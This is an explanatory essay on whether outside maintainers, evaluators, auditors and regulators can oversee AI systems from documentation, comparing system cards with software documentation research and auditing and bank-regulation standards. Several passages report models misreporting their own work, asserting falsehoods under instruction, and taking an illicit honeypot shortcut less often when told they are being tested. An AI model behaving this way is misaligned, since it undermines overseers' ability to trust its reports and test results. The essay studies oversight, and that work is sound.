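# Whether People Outside an AI Lab Can Oversee Its Systems Through Documentation

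## What it means to oversee an AI system from outside

Outside oversight of an AI system means judging, running or correcting a system that somebody else built. The people who do this rarely saw the system being developed. Most of what they know comes from what its developer wrote down: instructions for use, test results, arguments about safety and sometimes confidential records of design and training. Together, these records make up the system's technical documentation, whether or not they are public.

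### The people concerned

An outside maintainer is a person or firm that must run, adapt or repair a system that others built, such as a hospital engineer who connects a language model to patient records, or a small firm that trains a downloaded model further on its own contracts. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed schemes for documenting AI and 22 studies of how such schemes fare in use, and divides the people involved into producers and consumers of documents. Maintainers start out as consumers, so when the model fails, they must rely on what the producers recorded and what they can learn by trial.

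An outside reviewer is a person or organisation that judges an AI system without having built or operated it and without working for its developer. Independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests the most capable ("frontier") models, are outside reviewers. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), such evaluators have typically reached the model through an API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests and receive answers. They have therefore seen little of how the developer uses and monitors its models internally.

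Auditors compare a developer's conduct with its own statements or with a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines their task as verifying safety and security claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information", but notes that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and public products. Public rules have started to call for both evaluators and auditors. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as Charnock and colleagues note, and an Illinois statute requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an annual compliance audit.

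Regulators have powers that evaluators and auditors lack. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, lists the authority to order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions and withdraw certification. Volunteers have far less power. One of them, Mowshowitz (2026), worked through a new safety document from the developer Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, two days after the document's release. Mowshowitz complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, though most of the resulting decisions seemed good. Such volunteers depend on the developer's goodwill for anything beyond the published text. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing that access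 or facing legal threats.

### Four abilities

"Oversight" is a loose word, and a developer can satisfy a loose version of it by publishing a long PDF. A stricter version asks what the outsider is able to do. It comes to four abilities:

1. To understand how the system works, well enough to explain why it behaved as it did in a particular case.
2. To check a claim about it by some route other than taking the developer's word.
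3. To foresee the effect of a change, such as new instructions, further training or the loss of a filter.
4. To get a problem corrected, by fixing it or by making someone else fix it.

In practice, one of these can be present without the others. A tester can count a model's wrong answers without knowing why it gives them. A maintainer may fully understand a fault but have no access to the part that needs repair. A regulator may have the power to pull a product from the market but be unable to tell whether it should. Documents plausibly affect all four, but other things usually do too. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" for the conditions that make outside scrutiny possible, and lists documentation alongside traceable data and access to logs.

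### Models, systems and the documents about them

A model is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations. A language model takes in text and produces more of it. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward the model for good answers or finished tasks.

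An AI system is one or more models together with the instructions, tools, filters and monitoring around them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. In the preceding version, some of Fable's filters could switch a conversation to an older, less capable model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version reports slightly worse behaviour on several measures when this happened. So a true statement about "the model" can give an outsider a slightly inaccurate picture of the system a customer is using. Winecoff and Bogen report that researchers have for this reason urged developers to document the whole system as well as its components.

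An evaluation tests a model or system under set conditions, using a collection of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers publish evaluations in several kinds of document. A model card is a short, structured document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report, published with a release, on a system's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. A risk report presents a developer's argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models at once. Its chapter on models with bad aims is organized as a series of numbered claims, the first of which is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The system card for each new model then explains whether and how the model changes that argument.

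### Readable code and unreadable weights

Ordinary software has documentation too, and it is often incomplete or out of date. But software also has source code, a text that people can read and the machine carries out. When the manual and the code disagree, a competent outsider can read the code to find out what the program does. This is slow for a large program, and impossible for an outsider if the vendor keeps the source secret.

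A model's source code leaves out most of what an overseer wants to know. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects; after training, the knowledge of those objects is in millions of weights. Large language models have billions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that people design the training process, not the capabilities the network learns from it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) includes a comparison to a gardener who has watered and weeded around a tomato plant but still cannot say how the plant works.

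The weights are in one sense a complete record, since together with the code and the input they determine what the model computes, but nobody can yet read a trait such as honesty from them. In April 2025 Quanta Magazine credited mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, with helping to explain how language models represent concepts and perform certain simple tasks. Anthropic now uses such tools in its own safety assessments. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes one result from the system card for Mythos 5.2. The company looked inside the model for signs that it took a situation for a test and let that shape a real choice, and 43% of the audit transcripts scored high on this. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without the weights,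 an outside reader cannot repeat or extend the measurement. Nobody knows how much these tools will eventually reveal. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, expects real progress but also expects a "fundamental illegibility" to remain.

Descriptions of a model's training are just as hard to verify. The Mythos 5.1 system card describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in about two paragraphs. An outsider with the weights could not use them to determine which datasets the developer used, or which ones it filtered and how. Winecoff and Bogen observe that records of process cannot be deduced from a system's components and may be very difficult to reconstruct if nobody keeps them at the time.

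### Checking two sentences

Suppose a sorting program's manual includes the sentence "Records with equal keys keep their original order." A shop whose orders are already listed by date would rely on this when sorting them by city, to keep the orders within each city listed by date.

Suppose a program's documentation says that its sort keeps tied records in their original order. An outsider who doubts this can read the code. If the program uses merge sort, it splits the list into a left half and a right half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges them by repeatedly comparing the front records and moving the smaller one to the output. If the code takes the left record whenever left ≤ right, tied records stay in their original order, because everything in the left half came earlier in the list. This argument holds for every list. Testing the program on a few lists is a sensible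 precaution, but the proof does not depend on it.

That one reading also gives the stranger most of the other abilities. They now know why the program behaves as it does, and can predict that changing ≤ to < would break the guarantee, because the right-hand record would then go first at every tie. If the program has that fault, anyone with permission to edit it can fix it with a single keystroke.

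A system card might say, "The model rarely deceives its users." To check this, an outside reader first has to find out what counts as deceiving, and the Mythos 5.1 card offers more than one answer. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over training episodes on a set of tasks shared with earlier models. It flagged 0.18% of the episodes because the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the real rate is probably higher. Two investigator models also probed Mythos 5.1 in a total of about 4,100 simulated investigations, and a judge model scored the transcripts for many things, including unprompted and intentional deception. Anthropic warns that some of these scores reflect the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. They are therefore weak support for a word like "rarely". The card also says that Mythos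 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

An outsider can also test the model directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task that contains a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). On other tasks, Fable 5.2 described its solutions using numbers that differed from those in its code. peralice did this work in a few days and calls it very tentative, and one honeypot cannot show how often the model takes such shortcuts in ordinary use. But the results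 do show why a clean test result is hard to interpret, since a model that behaves better when it believes it is being tested may pass and still misbehave once deployed.

Testers can miss rare behaviour even when a model acts the same whether or not it is being tested. If a model deceives once in 10,000 conversations and a tester runs 4,100 independent ones, the chance of seeing no deception is (1 − 1/10,000)^4,100, or about 0.66. At a million conversations a day, the same model would deceive someone about 100 times. Testers can make deception more likely to appear by choosing provocative scenarios, but then the count no longer measures how often it occurs in normal use. OpenAI says this about its own deliberately difficult safety tests, and six days after publishing the Astra card it added a note warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.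 Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of investigations could characterise some behaviours well, and calls this an "inherent limitation" of behavioural evaluations.

If an outsider catches a model deceiving someone, the developer can train the model further, rewrite its instructions or put a filter in front of it, but can't simply correct a faulty line of code. Any of these changes may disrupt other behaviour, and checking for that requires another round of tests. Outsiders can try the same changes themselves if the model's weights are public. Otherwise, they have to persuade the developer to make them or have the authority to require it.

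The documents are still useful. Without them the stranger would not know which tests the developer ran, or that two products run on the same model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Documentation* (2024) calls documentation "a critical input to transparency and evaluation", which seems right but leaves open how much else they require. Which of the four abilities can a person get from documents alone, and which also require the weights, a chance to run the system, the employee-like access of an embedded assessment, or the power to compel a change?

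## What software maintainers learn from other people's documentation

Software maintainers have faced this question for decades, because programs often outlive the teams that write them and other people then have to change the code using whatever documents the first team left. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that such documents are never enough. Researchers have since run experiments in which only some programmers received design documents, so we can check how far his argument holds.

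### The theory in the programmer's head

On Naur's view, the main product of programming is knowledge that the programmers hold in their heads, and documentation is "an auxiliary, secondary product". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs in use have to change. The world around them changes, and using a program gives people ideas about what else it should do.
2. The people who built a program have a "theory" of it. The word comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can explain it, justify it and answer questions about it as well as do it. A programmer with a theory of a payroll program can say which part of the code deals with which fact about wages, why that part looks the way it does, and how best to fit in a new kind of bonus.
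3. Good changes depend on this theory. There are usually many ways to make a program do something new, and all of them may give the right output. Some extend the existing design. Others are patches that work today and make the next change harder. Only someone who understands the design can tell the difference.
4. Documents cannot fully convey the theory. To fit a new demand into a program, a programmer has to see that it resembles something the program already does. Naur holds that nobody can write down criteria for such resemblances, any more than for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes.

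If this is right, newcomers have to work alongside people who already have the theory, much as a student learns a musical instrument. Once those people have all left, the program is "dead", meaning that nobody can change it intelligently, even if it still runs and produces useful results. Naur says that re-establishing the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", and advises a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

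The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest to doubt. A writer who cannot state the criteria for a resemblance may still be able to teach it by example. Naur's own comparison is with Newtonian mechanics, where a student must learn to recognise the same laws in a pendulum and a planet. Physics textbooks teach this with worked problems. Naur also softens his conclusion almost as soon as he states it. He says that reviving a dead program is "at best costly" and that the new team may end up with a different theory from the original team's. A different theory might be good enough for a maintainer if it fits the code, but Naur worries that it may not fit.

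### A compiler and a factory monitor

The main evidence in Naur's paper is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a particular computer. Group A had written a good compiler for a language, L. Group B needed one for a slightly larger language, L + M, on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's work. Under a contract, group A gave group B the full program text with annotations, a great deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

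Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had not used facilities that were already part of the compiler's structure and that group A had documented at length. It proposed patches instead, which would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With this help, group B got the compiler it wanted.

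Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without any guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that many additions of different kinds had made the structure entirely ineffective.

Group A had not left anything out of the documents, at least on these points. Group B may have overlooked the relevant passages through haste. Naur does not say how closely the group read them, although he describes it as highly motivated. Another possible explanation is that someone looking for a way to add a feature does not recognise a passage about some general facility as the answer. Group A's members could make that connection as soon as they saw what group B was planning to do, without writing any more documentation.

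Naur's other case is a system for monitoring industrial production. Its producer adapted it to each customer's sensors and displays, and each installation had about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's own fault-finders had worked on the system full time for several years, beginning while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly ran into problems. The fault-finders traced these problems to a poor understanding of the existing documents and easily resolved them.

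Both cases are anecdotes that Naur either experienced or heard from people who were there. Nobody tried to extend the compiler without the documents, and group B might have done far worse without them. The compiler's decay over ten years may have had other causes, since there was no comparison with a similar compiler that stayed with its authors. The site programmers took their difficulties to the producer when the documents failed them, so Naur's account leaves out the times the documents worked. Unsurprisingly, people who have known a system for years cannot imagine what a stranger would want to read about it. Naur also ran no controlled experiments to support his argument, though he complains in the same paper that people recommend programming methods without running any.

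### Experiments with design diagrams

Premise 2, that building a program gives people a special understanding of it, had little direct testing until recently. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, checked a survey of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured how well people understood their own code. In their own experiment, 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short piece of Java by hand, produced another with an AI chatbot, and read only the task description for a third. They then looked for small errors that the researchers had planted in the code for all three tasks. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written than in the code they had generated, and worked 20% faster. This supports Naur, but the advantage is modest, the tasks were tiny, and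 the participants had worked with the generated code only a short time before.

The evidence on Premise 4, which is about documents, goes back further. In *The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance*, Arisholm, Briand and colleagues (2005) tested diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software. The diagrams showed what users could do with a system, how its code was divided into parts, and the order in which those parts called one another. The study used two programs of about 300 lines each, one for a cash machine and one for a drinks vending machine. All participants had a general description of the system, a precise specification of each change, and source code with comments on the more complex parts, but only some had the diagrams.

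The Oslo experiment involved 20 third-year students, who had eight hours to make four changes. The shares of correct solutions were:

| Change | Without diagrams (11 students) | With diagrams (9 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machine: print an account statement | 46% | 56% |
| Vending machine: add a coin-return button | 91% | 89% |
| Vending machine: add bouillon as a drink | 91% | 100% |
| Vending machine: check that ingredients are available | 46% | 89% |

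Only the last difference is statistically significant (p = 0.034, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the diagrams made no difference). That difference is between 8 of 9 students and 5 of 11.

Arisholm and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the difficulty of the last task. But students without diagrams got the first task wrong as often as the last, and diagrams barely helped with the first. Interviews and comments suggest that some of the benefit may have come from working on the diagrams rather than from having them. That would bring the result closer to Naur's picture of learning by doing than it first looks. Students with diagrams had to update them before moving on to the next task, and seven of the nine interviewed did this after they had finished coding. Four ignored the diagrams until then, and only two used them to find out where to make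 changes. By the last task, they had updated the vending machine's diagrams twice, and five reported realising that the diagrams would be useful. Four of the ten students interviewed from the other group had drawn their own diagrams by hand.

In Ottawa, Arisholm and colleagues had four groups of 17 to 22 fourth-year students, who each made two changes with diagrams and two without. The ingredients check, which had produced the large gap in Oslo, produced no gap here. There was a gap on a harder task, letting customers put together their own drink, where the median solution passed 5 of 12 tests with the diagrams and none without.

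For most of their analysis of this task, the researchers left out 11 students who had received diagrams but never handed in updated ones, reasoning that these students had probably not used them much. That is a sensible way to study how diagrams help people who use them, but it overstates the benefit of simply handing them out in an organisation. Among the remaining students, those with diagrams finished the code more than 20 minutes sooner, on an average of 145 minutes, but updating the diagrams then used up the time they had saved. On the three easier tasks, the students with diagrams took significantly longer overall, and their changes were no more correct.

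In Ottawa, Arisholm and colleagues worked out in advance which parts of the program a well-designed change would touch, then counted the changes that students made elsewhere. On the hardest task, about 41% of the solutions produced without diagrams contained at least one misplaced change, compared with none of those produced with diagrams. Group B's patches in the compiler story were mistakes of much the same kind, so the diagrams did convey some of the insight that Naur thought documents could not. However, the students' program was only about 300 lines long.

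Students working on toy programs are a poor stand-in for professional maintainers, so Dzidek and colleagues (2008), in *A realistic empirical evaluation of the costs and benefits of UML*, repeated the comparison with professional developers working on a real, non-trivial system over an extended period. Functional correctness was 54% higher on average in the group with UML documents (p = 0.03). This group also took 14% longer because it had to keep the documents up to date, and its design quality was 7% better overall, but both differences could easily be chance (p = 0.35 and p = 0.22, respectively).

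On the first change alone, design quality improved by 56%. One explanation is that documents matter most when the maintainer is newest to the system, and that developers without them gradually learn the design from the code. But this does not fit well with the student experiments, where the gains came late, and a single task is weak evidence.

The kind of document also seems to matter. A family of experiments with 86 participants tested diagrams from requirements analysis, the stage when a team works out what a system should do before deciding how to build it. The diagrams did not help people understand or modify the source code, as one would expect if maintainers mainly need to know how the code is organised and why. Text can also help. Arisholm and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with access to requirements, design documents, test reports and user manuals took about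 20% less time to work out how to make a change, and the most skilled maintainers benefited most.

On balance, the experiments count against the strong version of Naur's claim. Documents helped strangers make correct changes and, on at least one difficult task, changes that suited the design. The experiments don't rule out the weaker version, because none of them lasted ten years or compared documents with advice from the original authors, which is what group B needed.

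### Descriptions that a language model writes

People dislike writing documentation, and language models can now do it for them. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) proposes a demanding standard for this documentation. Under this standard, a description of a function (a short, named piece of a program) is complete if a language model can rebuild the function from the description and the rest of the file, without seeing the function itself.

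Their tool is meant to reach this standard by trial and error. It has a model write the function from the current description, compares the result with the original code, adds whatever would have prevented the differences to the description, and tries again, up to five times by default. The researchers tested it on 238 functions from real Python projects. For 53.4% of them, code rebuilt from the final description behaved like the original in the projects' own tests, compared with 34.0% when the model wrote the description in one go. Half of these functions were nine lines long or shorter, so even a short piece of code is hard to describe completely. The tests confirmed only 66.4% of the descriptions that the tool marked as complete. The researchers used a small, cheap model, and a stronger one would probably do better on both measures.

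Eghbali and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help people by asking 11 developers to make six small changes to unfamiliar code from well-known projects. Each developer worked on three tasks with the original description of the function and three with a generated one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the generated descriptions at 3.76 for help in understanding the code, against 2.58 for the originals (p = 0.0004). For help in changing the code, the ratings were 2.85 and 2.15. But the developers were no faster with the generated descriptions, as the average total time per task was 6.48 minutes in both conditions.

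This result is hard to interpret. The developers might have understood the code better without working faster, just as the professionals with UML documents made more correct changes without saving time. But Eghbali and colleagues report participants' ratings and times, not how many of their changes were correct, and readers are not always good judges of their own understanding. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) makes this point in its title about assertions, which are short logical statements that describe what a program should do. A reader who found a document helpful has therefore given only weak evidence that they could now find a fault.

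Eghbali and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a language model had to predict values in tests without seeing the code. It received only a function's signature (its name and the inputs it takes), a description and a test with one value missing. It got 58.3% of 480 predictions right with the original descriptions and 74.2% with the tool's. The researchers had kept only tests on which the same model got every value right when it could read the function, so the tool's descriptions closed less than half of the gap between the original documentation and the code.

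Language models have also led some recent writers to reject Naur's conclusion. A coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs, typically starts each session with no memory of the last. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) concludes that the theory of a program must now be kept outside anyone's mind, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect, run and check it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) gives prose a larger role and holds that well-written natural language is a very effective way to convey a program's theory.

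Agents have to work from text and whatever they can learn by running the program. This leaves open whether the text contains everything needed to make a good change, or whether an agent rebuilds its own theory of the program each time, as Naur thought a new team would have to. The question is easier to study with agents because a researcher can give the same agent the same task any number of times, with and without a document, while a human maintainer would remember the first attempt.

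### From programs to AI models

Some of this applies directly to AI systems. The filters, tools and monitoring around a model are mostly ordinary software, and a hospital engineer who maintains the connection between a model and patient records is in a similar position to group B. Good design documents should help that engineer make correct changes, especially difficult ones, but probably won't save much time.

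Every human participant in these experiments could read the source code, and many of them preferred to. They could therefore look up the answer when a diagram was vague, and had a chance of noticing when it was wrong. An outsider reading a system card can't check it this way, because nobody can yet read a model's weights as programmers read source code. The experiments measure what documents add to source code, so they provide no estimate of what documents achieve without it.

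It isn't obvious whether the lack of readable code should make us expect more or less from a model's documentation. Documents might matter more when there is nothing else to read. The prediction test by Eghbali and colleagues is some evidence for this, since better descriptions made a large difference to a reader who could not see the code. But the test also suggests that such a reader will still make mistakes that the code would have prevented. Those descriptions covered short functions with definite outputs, and the tool that wrote them could check them against the code. A developer who writes that a model "rarely" deceives people has no comparable source to check that claim against. *Knowledge as Code* rejects Naur's view outright, but it gives little reason for optimism here, because it places the theory of a program in the kind of text that a trained model lacks.

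Success is also harder to define for someone maintaining a model. Arisholm and colleagues could specify each change precisely and test whether a student had made it correctly. Someone who trains a model further to stop it giving risky medical advice has no complete specification of its other behaviour, so they cannot fully check that this behaviour has stayed the same.

A deeper difference is that Naur's programmers could explain why each part of their program was the way it was, while nobody who trained a large language model can do this for its weights. If a reviewer asks why the model gave a particular answer, the developer's staff may have to investigate it much as an outsider with the same access would. The staff do have a theory of another kind. They know why they chose one test over another, which training runs went wrong, what they tried before the current safeguards, and which results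 they privately distrust. They never write down much of this, and as Naur would predict, they may not think of some of it until somebody asks the right question.

That suggests consulting the builders is useful even when the documents are good. Group B discovered its misunderstandings by showing group A its plans, and rereading the documents might never have revealed them. An outside reviewer can similarly write down how they think a safeguard works, or what they think a test result means, and ask the developer's engineers to correct it. But group A had a contract to help and no obvious reason to hide a weakness in its compiler, while a developer under review may have several reasons to hide weaknesses in its system. The reviewer therefore also needs a way to check the corrections.

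## Deciding how much documentation is enough for a stranger

Financial auditors have had to decide how much documentation a stranger needs to understand their work. Long after an audit, an inspector may want to know whether it was sound, and by then the people who did it may have left, forgotten the details or gained a reason to defend it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of public companies' auditors. Its standard *AS 1215* requires them to keep enough records for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions.

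The PCAOB calls this property reviewability. In 2004 it explained that it had adapted the idea from government auditing, where General Accounting Office auditors had long reviewed audits they took no part in. The rule describes a reader, and records of any length are sufficient if that reader can follow them.

### What auditors must write down

The records must show who did the work and when they finished it, and who reviewed it and when (paragraph .06A). If the auditor tested a sample, the records must identify the items tested (.10). The records can list the items, for example by check number, or give a selection rule exact enough for someone else to pick the same ones, such as every 40th sales invoice from October to December, starting with number 452.

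Auditors must also keep any information on a significant issue that contradicts their final conclusion, along with records of what they did about it and any disagreement within the team (.08). The PCAOB allows one exception, for an apparent contradiction that turned out to rest on wrong or incomplete information. That seems reasonable, although it leaves the auditor to judge whether a contradiction was only apparent.

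If a record is missing, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence of having done the work. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but does not count on its own (.09). The PCAOB reasons that memories fade, staff move on, and people find it very hard to reconstruct their work months or years later. An early draft went further and borrowed a Californian rule that presumes undocumented work never happened unless the auditor can show otherwise. Some commenters objected that nobody could rebut this presumption if oral explanations didn't count, so the board dropped it but kept the rule on oral explanations. The same rule would suit interviews with an AI system's builders, which can reveal that a reviewer has misunderstood a safeguard but are weak evidence that a test took place.

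Auditors must finish their procedures and reviews before they release their report, and then have 14 days to assemble the complete file (.15). The limit was 45 days until the board shortened it (Federal Register, 2024). After the 14 days, they may add to the file but not delete anything from it, and each addition must include a date, a name and a reason (.16). Under a similar rule, a developer could still add a warning to a published system card, as OpenAI did with the GPT-6 Astra card, but it would have to keep the earlier version.

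Some commenters feared that this would increase the amount of documentation without improving it. The board replied that auditors need not record every conversation or interim conclusion. They should write more where the risk of a serious error is higher and where the work involved more judgment (.07). For an AI developer, that would mean documenting much more about whether a model helps people make weapons than about how well it translates.

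The comparison is limited because AS 1215 covers the auditor's working papers, not the documents of the company under audit. Investors see the company's financial statements and the auditor's report on them, while inspectors and successor auditors read the working papers. A system card is more like the financial statements, because a company is describing itself, but the developer also ran most of the tests and so did some of the auditor's job. AS 1215 is therefore a good guide to the file that should support a system card and to the notes an outside reviewer should keep, but a poorer guide to what the card itself should contain.

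### What bank regulators asked for, and then stopped asking for

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, applied to banks that build and use quantitative models for tasks such as measuring risks and valuing securities. Banks were to document the development and validation of each model in enough detail for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions.

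The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the guidance. In the full text (OCC, 2011), it notes that people who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and tells banks to give them incentives to do so. Naur's fault-finders are a good example of such people, since they could not think of any further documents that would help them.

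The OCC text also covers models that a bank buys. The vendor should provide evidence about the product's design, its test results, its limitations and the situations where it may cause problems. If the bank can't see the code, it may have to rely more on varying the inputs to see how the outputs change and on comparing the model with others. The bank should also learn as much as it can about the product in case the vendor goes out of business. A hospital that builds on a developer's language model is in much the same position.

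The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It has two sentences on documentation. The first reads "Adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management", and the second gives examples, such as keeping operations going and tracking recommendations. The guidance no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with the model, and each bank decides for itself what is adequate. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe or unlawful practices. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, but it still covers other kinds of AI model.

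The regulators cite fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and they want banks to match their effort to the risk. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks had spent heavily on meeting the old guidance, including its documentation standards. In practice, that guidance had become more prescriptive than the agencies intended, especially for small community banks. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", and promises a request for information about how banks use them.

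The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework fitted large language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests these systems and who challenges the results. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* is more sympathetic, and suggests that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework to keep up.

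Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests. It is a much weaker reason to stop asking whether a stranger can follow the records, since that question is the same for a credit model and a chatbot. The complaint about cost is more serious. It supports requiring less documentation for minor models, which AS 1215 also allows, but it doesn't show that strangers can do without records of the important ones.

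Regulators have since filled part of the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and documents for examiners to use. In November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, with "Documentation & Auditability" among its sixteen components. The framework sets no enforceable standards, as Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). Most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do, such as recording what a system is and is not designed to do, which data it can reach and when a person should review its work.

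### A checklist, and one claim worked through it

Most of these rules also apply to AI documents, whatever the law requires developers to write. Suppose a system card claims that "the model refused 98% of harmful requests", and a reviewer can see the file behind that claim. The claim and the answers below are invented.

| Question | Rule behind it | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model, and with what around it? | SR 11-7: list each variant that needs its own validation separately | A version from three weeks before release, without the product's filters |
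| Which requests? | AS 1215 .10: identify the items tested | 400 plainly worded requests from a public list, and 100 that staff had disguised |
| How many, and with what result? | AS 1215 .06A: extent and results | 500 requests, one attempt at each, 490 refusals |
| Who graded the replies, and how? | AS 1215 .06A: nature of the procedures | A language model, which counted any reply that opened with a refusal |
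| Who ran and reviewed the test, and when? | AS 1215 .06A and .15 | One engineer ran it; a colleague reviewed it two days after publication |
| What failed? | SR 11-7: limitations | 2 of the plain requests and 8 of the disguised ones |
| What did the team leave out? | AS 1215 .08: keep contrary evidence | 40 requests, dropped as ambiguous after the team saw the replies; the model had complied with 25 |
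| What does the conclusion assume? | SR 11-7: key assumptions | That users try only once; the team tested no harmless requests |
| What has changed since? | AS 1215 .16: date, name and reason | Somebody reworded the grading rule, with no date or name |

The 98% figure does not describe the product, because customers use a later version with filters around it. The product's figure could be higher, because the filters stop some requests, or lower, if the last three weeks of training made the model more compliant.

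The choice of requests also has a large effect on the refusal rate. The model refused 398 of the 400 plain requests, or 99.5%, but only 92 of the 100 disguised ones. If half of the requests had been disguised, it would have refused about 96%. The 92% rate for disguised requests is more relevant to a reader worried about determined attackers.

A score of 49 out of 50 is also 98%, so the reader needs to know how many requests were tested. If the requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would be roughly 1% to 4% with 10 failures in 500, and almost zero to about 11% with 1 failure in 50. These intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that staff chose requests unlike the ones real users send.

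The grading may also be wrong. Suppose the reviewer rereads 100 of the 490 responses graded as refusals and finds that 3 open with an apology and then supply what the user wanted. At that rate, about 15 of the 490 were failures, and the score drops to about 95%.

The 40 missing requests make a bigger difference. If they belong in the test, the developer's own grading gives 505 refusals out of 540, or 93.5%, and correcting for the grading error lowers this to about 91%. The failure rate is then about 9% instead of 2%, even though the team correctly reported what it had counted. The team may have been right to drop these requests, since harmless requests don't belong in the test. But it dropped them after seeing the replies, and a stranger can judge that choice only if the file contains the requests and the reasons for dropping them.

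The remaining answers reveal gaps that the reviewer can't fill by calculation. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, so the result means little without the refusal rate for harmless requests. The review came too late to prevent a mistake from reaching the public. Nobody dated the change to the grading rule, so the reviewer can't tell which wording produced the 490.

A developer could answer every question on the checklist and still be wrong or lying. The answers can show a reader what a claim means and where to test it, but only if there are records behind them. The PCAOB similarly warns that a signed-off list of audit steps should not generally be the only evidence that somebody carried them out. Each answer should lead to records the reviewer can open, such as the requests, replies and grades. Most of these records don't need to be in the system card, and some would be unwise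 to publish, because a list of disguised requests that worked would also show people how to misuse the system.

### Who the stranger is

A more expert reader needs less explanation, so the choice of reader largely determines how much a developer has to write. When the PCAOB drafted its standard, some commenters argued that only a partner with many years' experience could understand all the work in an audit. The board chose a less expert reader, an "experienced auditor" who has a reasonable understanding of audits and has studied the company's industry and the accounting issues that arise in it.

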